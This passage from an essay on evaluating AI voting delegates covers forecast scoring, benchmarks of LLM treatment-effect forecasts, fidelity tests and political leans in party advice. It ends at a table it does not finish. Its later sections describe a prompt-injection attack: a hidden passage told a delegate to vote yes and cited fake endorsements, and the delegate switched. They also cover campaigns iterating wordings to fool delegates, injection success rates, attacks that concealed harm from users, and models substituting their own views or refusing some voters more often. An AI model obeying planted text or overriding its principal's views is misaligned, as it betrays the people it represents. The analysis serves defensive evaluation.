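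Chen and colleagues prove that the manager can make honesty the best strategy for each forecast only by giving every option some chance of being chosen, even those that look bad. The simplest method is to divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose the manager picks the favourite 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time. The manager then divides a score for the favourite by 0.95 and a score for the other developer by 0.05, which is the same as multiplying it by 20. The larger multiplier offsets the smaller chance of being scored, so on average both forecasts count equally and the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice.

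The drawback is that the manager hires the apparently worse developer one time in 20. Reducing this to one time in 1,000 would mean multiplying the scores from those rare hires by 1,000, so the possible payout grows without limit as the choice becomes less random. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reduces this drawback by using several forecasters, which lets the decision-maker randomise only among options they would be willing to choose anyway.

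If a developer trains an AI system only on the results of adopted policies, the training could reward forecasts that steer decisions towards policies with predictable effects, whether or not those policies are good. Choosing policies at random could reduce this problem, but an electorate is unlikely to set its minimum wage by lottery. The problem would be more serious for a system that advises a city council than for a delegate with one vote among thousands, whose forecast barely affects which policy wins.

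Another approach is to ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts. In a later article, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen and colleagues analyse this approach for a single expert whose incentives match the decision-maker's. A recommendation suits a delegate, whose job is to pick a vote, but it gives the principal no probabilities to check.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

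Forecasts about the weather don't affect the weather, but a forecast of job losses could lead employers to stop hiring. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets decide policy, overlooks this difference. Ordinary prediction markets earned their reputation for accuracy on events they don't influence, so that accuracy might not carry over to futarchy.

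A forecast about the treaty could make itself true. Suppose a widely trusted forecast of 2% would drive away donors and diplomats, leaving the treaty with a 2% chance, while a forecast of 15% would keep them working on it and give it a 15% chance. Either forecast would be correct once published, so a calibration test gives no basis for choosing between them.

The Brier score favors the 2% forecast over the 15% one. A correct forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.02 at 2% and 0.13 at 15% (lower is better). Training a system on its Brier score could therefore teach it to make events more predictable, even when its users would prefer the less predictable outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes scoring forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what another loses. If two forecasters both give the treaty a 2% chance, they tie, and neither gains from making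 the outcome more predictable.

One person's private delegate won't have this effect. It becomes a concern when a forecast is public and many people act on it.

### Predicting the results of trials

The most useful evidence on policy forecasting comes from randomised trials. Because chance determines who gets the treatment, the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates its causal effect. Researchers can score a causal forecast by comparing it with that difference.

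In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested six LLMs this way. Economists often register a trial's design publicly before they have results. Vivalt gave the models these registrations and asked them to forecast the effects without web access. She used only papers whose first results appeared in 2026, after the relevant model's training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The sample for GPT-6 Astra is smaller, with 862 questions from 21 papers, because its knowledge runs to April.

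She measured effects in standard deviations (SD), which puts outcomes such as incomes and test scores on a common scale. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD and its average error was 0.098 SD. The table compares average squared errors on the 21 most recent papers, and lower is better. The second column covers only questions with a known margin of error and subtracts the noise in the trials.

| Forecast | Average squared error | With trial noise removed |
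|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Every model beat both simple rules. Astra's squared error was 39% below that of the better rule, or 55% below with the noise removed. The newer models perform very similarly, so a principal would gain little by waiting for the latest one.

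The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, but for GPT-5.1 the figure was only 65.3%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a delegate could leave a vote to its principal when the range is too wide to settle it.

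Whether these errors are small enough depends on the vote. If 60% of a city's low-skilled adults have jobs, the 2% fall in employment that worries the minimum-wage voters would lower that share to 58.8%, a change of about 0.024 SD. Astra's median error is more than twice as large. Its errors are probably smaller for policies with small effects, and some of the error is noise in the trials, but the result doesn't show that Astra could tell a 1% fall in employment from a 3% fall.

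The trials also differ from a typical ballot measure. One of Vivalt's questions was how a pricing scheme affects the chance that a shop visitor buys something. Only two of the 39 papers she started with were not randomised, and those were on school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food stamps. Her sample is also weighted towards detailed registrations, and studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast. A ballot measure may come with a long legal text but no statement of which outcomes researchers will measure, or when.

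Humans have a mixed record on such questions. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted the results quite well. Academics did slightly better than others, but expertise in the particular field didn't help. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier test on a single experiment about emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

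### Answers the model may remember

Older trials are easier to collect, but a model may have read about their results. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used an LLM to predict the results of 276 experiments from well-known economics research and reported 78% accuracy. The model did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments came from published work, the model may have recalled some of the results rather than predicted them.

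To guard against this, Vivalt searched for earlier mentions of the results in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the final sample but flagged some from papers she had already excluded, so asking can catch at least some leaks. She also removed the most accurately forecast papers, up to about half the sample, in case the models had seen them. The models' forecasts for the remaining papers were still more accurate than using the average effect as the forecast.

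Economic statistics are even more exposed, because models read the same figures many times in training. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that LLMs could often reproduce past economic and financial values almost exactly. Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date didn't prevent this. *Detecting Lookahead Bias* offers a statistical test of whether a model's forecasts are more accurate for the values it is more likely to remember.

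Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, check whether a model follows an instruction to ignore what happened after a certain date. In one example, they told a model that it was May 2005, gave it the current interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for the US central bank's interest rate a year later. They told it to ignore everything after May 2002 except those figures. They then changed the date to February 2030, kept the figures the same, and asked again. A model that follows the instruction should give the same range of answers both times.

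They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 answers for each version. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed. On the 2005 question, Kimi-K2 gave a sensible argument for steady quarter-point rises and forecast 5.0%, exactly where the rate stood in May 2006. A reader can't tell from the argument whether the model worked the figure out or remembered it.

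Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a model could also fail because its answers depend on the date for some other reason. When they varied only the future date, though, the answers mostly changed much less. The three models also answered without extended reasoning, so newer models could behave differently. Even if nothing leaks, tests on past data have another problem, because a model has much more information about the politics and economy of 2005 than about the months after its training ended, when it will have to make real forecasts.

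Waiting for new data avoids the memory problem. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) has models estimate economic indicators before their official release. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) tests labour-market forecasts mostly on data from after the models' training, but acknowledges that this leaves few data points. Both test whether a model can predict where the economy is heading, but a voter also needs to know how much of the change is due to the policy.

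### Pilots, budgets and economists

A pilot scheme can provide the missing comparison. If a government first introduces a policy in randomly chosen districts, the delegate can forecast how outcomes there will differ from those in other districts before the results come out. A series of such pilots would give a better record for local policy than any tournament. The policy's effect may still change when it covers everyone. For example, a training scheme for 500 people may help them partly by getting them jobs that others would have had, and this gain would shrink if everyone took the course.

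Before a vote, budget offices often publish what they expect a measure to cost or raise, so the principal can later check both their forecast and the delegate's against the actual figure. A new tax is an especially good test because it would have raised nothing if the measure had failed, so nobody has to estimate the alternative. The comparison is harder if the tax drives people away and reduces the revenue from other taxes.

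The principal can compare the delegate with experts on effects that nobody can measure directly. The Kent Clark Center asks a panel of economists to vote on policy statements and say how confident they are. One statement is that the UK has grown substantially less in the ten years since the Brexit referendum than it would have inside the European Union. Policy votes need causal judgments like this one. The delegate should answer before the panel's votes are public, so that it can't copy them.

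Agreement with the panel doesn't prove that the delegate is right, because the economists' answers can't be scored either. Words like "substantially" in the questions also leave room for interpretation. One panellist, asked whether a waiver of US shipping rules would substantially lower petrol prices, thought it might reduce regional price gaps and wondered whether that counted. The principal also shouldn't give much extra weight to the most confident economists, since DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate.

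Disagreements are more informative because they give the principal something specific to check. The Center also asked whether restricting large investors from buying single-family homes would make home ownership more affordable. One economist replied that these investors own only about one in 300 such houses, so the restriction would have no overall effect. If a delegate votes for the restriction because it expects prices to fall, it should be able to explain how investors who own so few houses could raise prices. Their purchases might, for example, be concentrated in a few cities.

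## Testing whether the system votes as the voter would

A delegate with perfect forecasts can still vote wrongly if it has the wrong values. In the minimum-wage example, a delegate that used the first voter's scores would vote wrongly for the second at a 25% forecast. Neither voter can see which scores the delegate used, but both can compare its votes with their own. Fidelity is how often the delegate votes as the voter would, measured on votes the delegate hasn't seen.

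### Holding back votes

The test requires many of the principal's own votes. An investor may already have voted on enough shareholder proposals. A citizen who has seen only a dozen ballot measures can say how they would vote on 150 real ones from other states, using the same summaries that the system will read. The principal has to decide before seeing the system's answers, unlike Scott Alexander, who read Claude's advice before settling his ballot.

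The system gets 50 of the principal's votes, along with a questionnaire or an interview about the principal's values, and predicts the other 100. Measures that closely resemble each other, such as two school bonds, should all go in the 50 or all go in the 100. Otherwise the system can score well by copying the principal's vote on one measure to a similar one. A principal who rewrites the instructions after seeing the result needs a new set of votes for the next test.

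The agreement rate means little without a simple rule to compare it with. If voting the party line matches 80 of the 100 votes and the delegate matches 85, the delegate's net gain is five. It might have got 12 votes right that the party line got wrong, and 7 wrong that the party line got right. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen more than a third of the time. By the formula used earlier for comparing two forecasters, detecting this gain reliably would take about 590 held-back votes, and few voters would sit through that many. A test of 100 votes is enough to identify a bad delegate, but usually too small to show that a decent one beats the party line.

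The voter's own inconsistency also limits the score. Suppose a voter goes through 30 of the measures again a month later and changes three votes. If the changes are random slips, a perfect model of this voter's views would still mispredict about five votes in 100.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement makes a delegate look better than it is when most votes go one way. Suppose an investor sided with the company's board on 95 of 100 proposals and opposed it on five. One delegate tries to identify the exceptions. Another always votes with the board and still matches the investor on 95 proposals, though it misses all five exceptions.

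| | Always votes with the board | Picks out exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Votes matched, out of 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Matched when the investor backed the board | 95 of 95 | 86 of 95 |
| Matched when the investor opposed it | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average of the two rates | 50% | 85% |

The first delegate has the higher agreement rate but gets every vote wrong on which the investor had an objection. Averaging the agreement rates for votes with and without an objection corrects for this, although a rate based on five votes is very uncertain.

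A similar problem affects published scores. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), LLMs played individual members of the parliament and predicted their votes with a weighted F1 score of about 0.79. For yes votes, F1 combines the share of predicted yes votes that were right with the share of actual yes votes that the model found. The weighted version averages the F1 scores for all the options, weighted by how common each option is, so a model can score well while failing on a rare one. The LLMs predicted abstentions poorly. A member's national party was the strongest predictor, so following the party line is a sensible baseline for a delegate to beat.

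Errors should also count for more on votes the voter cares more about. Say a voter gives ten of the 100 measures a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1, for a total of 140 points. A delegate that misses 15 minor votes scores 125 points, or 89%. Another misses only ten votes, but eight of them are important, so it scores 98 points, or 70%, and is clearly the worse choice even though it agrees with the voter more often.

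Where the principal has scored the outcomes, as in the minimum-wage example, the scores can supply the weights. A wrong vote lowers the first voter's expected score by 1.0 point at a 25% forecast, but by only 0.04 at 37%, because yes and no are almost equally good for that voter at 37%.

### Digital twins in Brazil

An early test of this kind used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes how he, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo built "digital twins", models that stand in for individual voters. On a public website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

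The researchers trained six LLMs on data from half of the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's policies and a policy outside his programme, the rule predicted 71% of the choices correctly and every model predicted at least 80%. The rule makes no prediction when both policies come from the same candidate, but the models still predicted between 65% and 77% of those choices correctly. A voter who already knows their party would gain most from a delegate on choices like these.

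In this test, the models behind the twins received each new volunteer's politics, age, sex, education and location, but none of that person's choices. They predicted what someone of that description would want, so two neighbours with the same description would get the same delegate. In a separate exercise, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 some of each person's own choices, and its predictions then did more to recover the whole group's ranking of the policies. This suggests that past votes are worth collecting, but it doesn't show that each person's twin improved.

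All six models predicted left-wing volunteers more accurately than conservative ones, and college-educated people more accurately than those without a college education. Some models also changed their answer in more than 30% of cases when the order of the two policies was reversed. A principal can easily detect this by asking every question in both orders.

The six models date from 2023 and 2024, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current systems. Gudiño-Rosero judged LLMs not ready for real use in this role. In later work he modelled Swiss parties, building an AI agent for each lawmaker from parliamentary records for 2003 to 2023. He tested the agents on 12 proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. The statements they produced often covered more of a party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre parties. This test measured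 how well a text covers a range of opinions, not whether any agent votes as its lawmaker would.

### A design for shareholders

Shareholder voting should be a good setting for testing whether an AI votes as the investor would, because investors face hundreds of similar proposals a year. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every investor in a fund an AI representative that learns from a questionnaire, open-ended answers and regular updates. Few investors have signed up when funds let them choose a voting policy. In Vanguard's pilot, 2% of eligible investors did, and they had to pick from a short menu of ready-made policies.

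For each proposal, an LLM estimates the probability that each investor would support it. The fund then adds these up, weighted by money:

support = *v*₁*π*₁ + *v*₂*π*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*π*ₙ,

where *v* is an investor's share of the fund and *π* is that investor's probability of support. The fund can split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority.

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or no before adding them up, but the choice can decide the vote. Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and the system estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 55%, 20% and 10%. The weighted sum is 0.33 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.40, or 40% support, so a fund that follows the majority votes no. Rounding counts the largest investor as a yes and the other two as noes, so support rises to 60% and the fund votes yes. Keeping the probabilities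 seems better if they are calibrated.

In a fund with a million investors, random errors in predicting individuals' votes would mostly cancel out in the total, but a bias in the same direction across all predictions would add up. A fund therefore needs to check the direction of the errors as well as their number.

Fulay and colleagues propose a system but do not test it. To validate it, they would collect investors' real votes on existing proposals and check whether the system predicts them. They expect long interviews to help, because earlier research found that such interviews made predictions of survey answers more accurate and less biased. They also distinguish "voting preference fidelity", which can be measured using votes withheld from the system, from "preference quality", which is whether the investor had learned enough about the proposal to have a considered view.

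### What happened on Habermolt

*Habermolt* offers evidence from a platform in real use, which by May 2026 had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents, which had submitted 2,404 opinions. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a profile, and can then join discussions without asking the user, though it is supposed to do so only when it judges that it knows enough about the user's views.

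The opinions that agents wrote without first interviewing the user were suspiciously alike. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, opinions within the same discussion averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied.

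Similar opinions may still be faithful, since users of the platform may agree with each other. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may have more distinctive views. Still, it is hard to believe that two-thirds of the users in a discussion would have begun their opinions with the same words. Opinions from agents with longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15). This suggests that a delegate should ask the voter about the particular measure before an important vote instead of relying on a general profile.

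Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform ever revised one. The other 83 did not necessarily approve of what their agents submitted, because many may never have looked at it. The revisions are also hard to interpret, since a user might revise an opinion because the agent misrepresented them or because they changed their mind, and only the first is the agent's error. *Habermolt* suggests asking users which it was, and a principal who keeps a list of the delegate's errors should also record the reason for each correction.

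### Party advice in Germany

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) ran a more recent test with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, using the views of 6,022 voters from a survey taken after Germany's 2025 election. They told the model where each voter stood on taxes and public spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to that voter, but not the voter's age, class or education. The model then recommended a party for each voter.

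Their simple rule scores each party by its distance from the voter, weighted by importance:

score = −(*w*₁|*x*₁ − *z*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *z*₂| + *w*₃|*x*₃ − *z*₃|).

Here *x* is the voter's position from 1 to 11, *z* is the party's position according to a survey of experts, and *w* is the issue's importance from 1 to 5. The weights can change which party scores higher. Suppose a voter stands at 9 on immigration, with importance 5, and at 4 on taxes, with importance 2, and two parties share the voter's position on climate. If one party is at 8 on both immigration and taxes, it scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 4) = −13. If the other is at 5 on immigration and 4 on taxes, it scores −20, although its unweighted distance is smaller (4 rather than 5).

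Gemini chose the same party as the rule for just under 70% of voters. Its choice was closer to voters' stated views than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, the same party in just over a third, and further away in about 12%. The gain in closeness was 43% larger for the voters least interested in politics than for the most interested.

This is encouraging for voters with little time, but the study both compares Gemini with the rule and uses the rule to score it. The rule gets the highest possible score by definition, so the study can't show whether Gemini ever improved on it. Matching the actual votes of just over a third of voters is also a poor result. The Christian Democrats won 28.5% of the national vote, so recommending them to everyone might have matched nearly as many. Three issues leave out most of what decides a vote, including the candidates and a party's record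 in office.

Gemini's disagreements with the rule also tended to favour the far-right AfD. Gemini recommended the party to 29% of voters, while the rule recommended it to about 19% and only 15% reported voting for it. The left-wing party Die Linke got 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the rule's. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the rule matched with other parties on the right. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that heavy media coverage may have given the AfD more weight in the training data, or that Gemini places the parties differently from the experts. They didn't test either explanation.

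### Japan's February 2026 election

A larger experiment in Japan found a pull in the opposite political direction. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) wrote 1,100 invented voter profiles and repeated them across days and five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, making 36,300 queries in the last week of the campaign. Each profile gave a sex, a region, and whether the voter lived in a city or the country. Most also gave an opinion on one of 12 issues, labelled as the voter's most important. The models searched the web and named one of 11 parties.

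Voters' stated opinions moved a party's share of the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details moved it by 0.5 to 7 points. A delegate ought to give opinions much more weight than demographics, and this result compares well with that of the Brazilian twins, which had only a description of the person to work with.

But left-wing opinions mostly led to recommendations for one party, the Japanese Communist Party, even where other parties held the same position. Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment in March with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found the same pattern. The table shows how much an opinion changed a party's share of recommendations, in percentage points, compared with profiles that gave no opinion.

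| Voter's opinion and party recommended | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast (web) | Grok 4.1 Fast (web and X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist constitution: Communists | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Base social insurance on ability to pay: Communists | +16 | +80 | +76 | +86 | +96 |
| End the consumption tax on food: Communists | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |
| Keep the consumption tax: Liberal Democrats | −5 | +64 | +32 | −28 | −28 |

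The economic questions show why a single figure for a model's political lean isn't much use. Four of the five models almost always recommended the Communists to a voter with left-wing views on social insurance, but hardly ever to one who wanted to end the tax on food. GPT-5 Mini recommended the Liberal Democrats, Japan's main conservative party, to voters who wanted to keep the tax, while Grok steered those voters away from the party.

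The models didn't favour the left when they were given no opinion. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of cases. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini mostly declined to answer.

Tests with invented voters show how a model breaks ties, but they don't measure fidelity directly, because an invented voter has no real vote to match. If three parties agree with a voter on the only issue mentioned, a fair system would spread its recommendations among them or ask another question.

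### Where a lean gets in

Miyazaki and Hall trace the Communist result to the sources the models searched. The party runs a newspaper on an open website, and the models often classified the paper as news media. Major Japanese newspapers, by contrast, restrict AI crawlers. The Communist site was among the most-cited sources for several models.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every detail. The version of Grok that searched only the web relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, while GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party websites in 42% of its answers. Yet Grok recommended the Communists to left-wing profiles more consistently. Gemini almost never showed its sources. A direct test would be to rerun the same profiles with the party's site removed from the search results. Election commissions could publish every party's positions in a standard machine-readable format,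 a remedy listed in Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* that would help whether or not the explanation is right.

Training can also bias how a system votes. *From Delegates to Trustees* asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic for their own view of various policies, without describing any voter. On contested policies, their default answers tended to be liberal. These models are old, and the German result shows that a newer one can err in the other direction, at least in its choice of party.

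The developer's rules can add political bias by making a model refuse some voters more often than others. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 16% of left-wing profiles, 21% of right-wing ones, and 38% of those that opposed admitting more foreign workers. If a delegate treats a refusal as an abstention, the voters it refuses more often lose more of their votes. Tests of whether a model argues both sides equally well, like the one Anthropic runs before each launch, wouldn't reveal this difference.

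The instructions a system receives also affect its votes. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, each policy came in two versions, so that a yes to one meant a no to the other. GPT-4o Mini's position on tariffs and genetically modified food depended on which version it got. A principal can repeat the held-back votes with the wording reversed, and separately with web search switched off, to see which one changes the votes.

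The voter can test whether the delegate's errors lean toward its own views by asking it for its own position on each of the 100 measures. Suppose the voter disagrees with the delegate on 50 of them, and 13 of the delegate's 15 errors fall in that half. If errors were equally likely in both halves, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The delegate is then probably voting its own position when it can't predict the voter's.

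### Voting as a better-informed self

A delegate that perfectly imitated a voter would also copy the voter's mistakes. A voter who believes a measure costs nothing may vote yes and regret it after reading the budget. A delegate that knew the cost and voted no would lose a point on the held-back test, even though the voter might later prefer that vote. Fulay and colleagues therefore hope that AI representatives will eventually vote as investors would if they had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. They link this to "extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

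Having a system vote as the voter would if better informed is an attractive aim, particularly for technical questions that few voters would ever study. But that better-informed voter never casts a vote, so the real voter has no such votes to hold back for testing the system.

*From Delegates to Trustees* shows what can go wrong. For 100 invented American voters, the models first predicted each vote as an instructed delegate would cast it. They then acted as trustees, estimating how well the voter would fare under a yes and under a no, in the short term and in the long term. One version combined the two estimates as

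*a* × short-term score + (1 − *a*) × long-term score

and chose the higher total. Suppose a yes vote scores 70 in the short term and 40 in the long term, and a no vote scores 50 in both. The trustee votes yes if *a* is above one-third and no if it is below. Somebody has to choose *a*, and the voter's past votes may not reveal it.

When the long term got most of the weight, votes moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested questions, votes moved towards the model's own default. The share agreeing with that default rose from 19% to 62% among Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% among Democratic ones.

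Economic policy shows the same drift, with exceptions. On raising the minimum wage, agreement with the default position rose from about two-thirds to between 95% and 99% in three of the models, but fell from 36% to 28% in Claude Sonnet. On a state pension for everyone over 65, agreement reached at least 98% in all four models. Most economists oppose raising tariffs, and so did every model by default, but GPT-4o Mini's agreement with that position dropped from 64% to 3% when it acted as a trustee, which is a reason for caution about weaker models.

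The Republican profiles might have moved because study would change such voters' minds, or because the model replaced their opinions with its own. We can't tell which from invented voters. The results on expert consensus don't help either. The models' defaults matched the experts on every one of those questions, so a model that voted its own view would have looked just as well informed.

A better check would compare the delegate's votes with those of people who have studied the measures. Researchers could have 200 voters decide on 20 measures, then give a randomly chosen half a balanced briefing and time with experts before everyone votes again. The delegate would see only the first votes and predict the second. The group without the briefing would show how many votes change anyway.

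A delegate should do better than a simple rule that assumes nobody changes their mind. If studying the issue would change 10 votes in 100, that rule matches 90. A delegate that predicts 30 changes, including all 10 real ones, matches only 80, because it also overrules the voter on 20 votes that study would not have changed.

Assemblies offer another way to test delegates. Fulay and colleagues discuss a proposal for about 150 randomly selected investors to hear from experts and set guidelines for a fund. Each member's delegate could predict that member's final position before the meetings start. A mismatch wouldn't always mean the delegate is flawed, since members also influence one another, and investors who accept the invitation may differ from those who don't.

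The principal can also review the cases where the delegate would vote differently from them. For each one, the delegate would state the fact behind its vote, such as the measure's cost, and the principal would decide whether that fact changes their mind. This takes little effort, but a fluent one-sided explanation can persuade people of things that aren't true, so the principal should see the strongest argument for each vote.

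The principal can test part of the problem by putting the forecasts into the questions. For example, one question could ask for a vote on the minimum wage assuming a 25% risk of job losses, and another could assume 45%. The answers reveal the voter's values without the voter's factual errors, and the principal can hold some of the answers back as before. The delegate's own forecasts then need separate testing against outcomes. This method works only to the extent that studying an issue changes what people expect and not what they value. A briefing that introduced the first voter to a family living with long-term unemployment might move his −5 closer to the second voter's −10.

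## Testing for manipulation and hidden disloyalty

The tests described so far use forecasting questions and ballot measures whose writers weren't trying to fool an AI system. Once a delegate's vote is worth controlling, some people will try to control it, and they may include those who write the text it reads.

Suppose a delegate votes the wrong way on 2% of ordinary proposals because it misunderstands them. Most principals could live with that. But a campaign that knows which model the delegate uses can write 50 versions of its proposal, try them all on its own copy of the model, and submit whichever one works. If each version has an independent 2% chance of fooling the delegate, the chance that at least one succeeds is

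1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

The real figure might be lower because versions of one proposal have a lot in common, or higher because the campaign can learn from its failures. We can't tell which from the delegate's record, because it only gives an average over text that nobody picked to mislead the delegate.

### Hall's experiments

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes building a delegate for himself in early 2026 and then attacking it. He first worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write down his views on how companies should be run. He likes transparency, distrusts concentrated power and dislikes proposals that substitute ideology for evidence. As a deliberately difficult test, he picked a proposal from Microsoft shareholders asking the company to publish a report on how its AI might endanger human rights. The delegate recommended voting no,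 on the grounds that the human rights framing hid a contested ideological question beyond the company's purview. Hall agreed with both the vote and the reasoning.

He then added a passage that the AI would read but a person would not see. It instructed AI advisers to vote for the proposal, described it as a simple request for transparency, and claimed that BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street, ISS and Glass Lewis all backed it. The delegate switched to yes. Hall says newer models often detect such passages and object to them, but are sometimes still fooled.

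Hall blames the made-up endorsements. He may be right, but the passage also contained a direct order, and calling the proposal a transparency request appealed to one of his stated values. Anyone repeating the test should add these elements one at a time, because they need different defences.

His second delegate imitated ISS. He gave Claude Sonnet 4 a written summary of the firm's principles and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals from recent years. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. Small edits to the instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the agreement rate.

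The 90% agreement rate is probably too high. Hall seems to have adjusted the instructions on the same proposals he used to measure agreement, and the model's training data may have included reports of some of ISS's recommendations. The rate is also imprecise. If the delegate matched ISS on 32 of the 35 proposals, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%.

Various reframings swayed a model without those instructions, but the ISS imitation was harder to manipulate. Still, Hall got it to change its vote on a proposal that Disney publish a quantitative report on its diversity programmes. The imitation at first opposed the proposal, as ISS had, on the grounds that the request strayed into managing the company's operations. It switched to yes after Hall added a visible "evaluation framework" section, which included claims that the subject was a priority for institutional investors and that major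 asset managers had publicly supported these ideas. Hall concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal, which has to follow a standard format.

Hall's evidence is two flipped votes on two older models, and he doesn't say how often he repeated each query. An LLM can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so either flip might be chance. The experiments show that such attacks can work, but they don't give a success rate.

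### Proposals written for machines

Hall expects proposal writing to turn into prompt engineering, which means wording text so that a model responds as the writer wants. He imagines a 2028 California ballot with twelve measures, in which 40% of voters use some form of AI help. The sponsors of a housing measure test its language on the major models and put phrases that the models associate with being "pro-housing" into its opening findings. The opposing arguments end up using language that the models have learned to discount as coming from special interests. The measure passes, and it is unclear whether the voters or their AI systems chose it.

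This is a forecast, and Hall doesn't offer a real case. He compares it to how websites came to write for search engines, and the incentive is similar. He and his colleagues Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer estimate that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT for political advice.

A campaign can privately test a thousand versions of a message overnight on the model behind voters' delegates, using a fresh copy each time. The focus groups that campaigns already use to test slogans get tired and remember earlier versions. The resulting text need not contain anything hidden or even false, so a security filter would have no reason to flag it. A wording that fools one delegate may also fool every other delegate built on the same model.

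The campaign usually won't know the private instructions a principal has given the delegate. That should make the campaign's rehearsals less reliable, particularly if the instructions are detailed, and it is a good reason not to publish them.

### How newer models resist planted instructions

Security researchers call Hall's first attack prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks through a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the system did something harmful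 and concealed it from the user, so a principal can't rely on a delegate's own explanation to reveal that someone has tampered with the delegate.

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can succeed much more often when repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on another Gray Swan benchmark that uses especially strong attacks, prompt injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

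Models released since then do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives September results for 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan ran in 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
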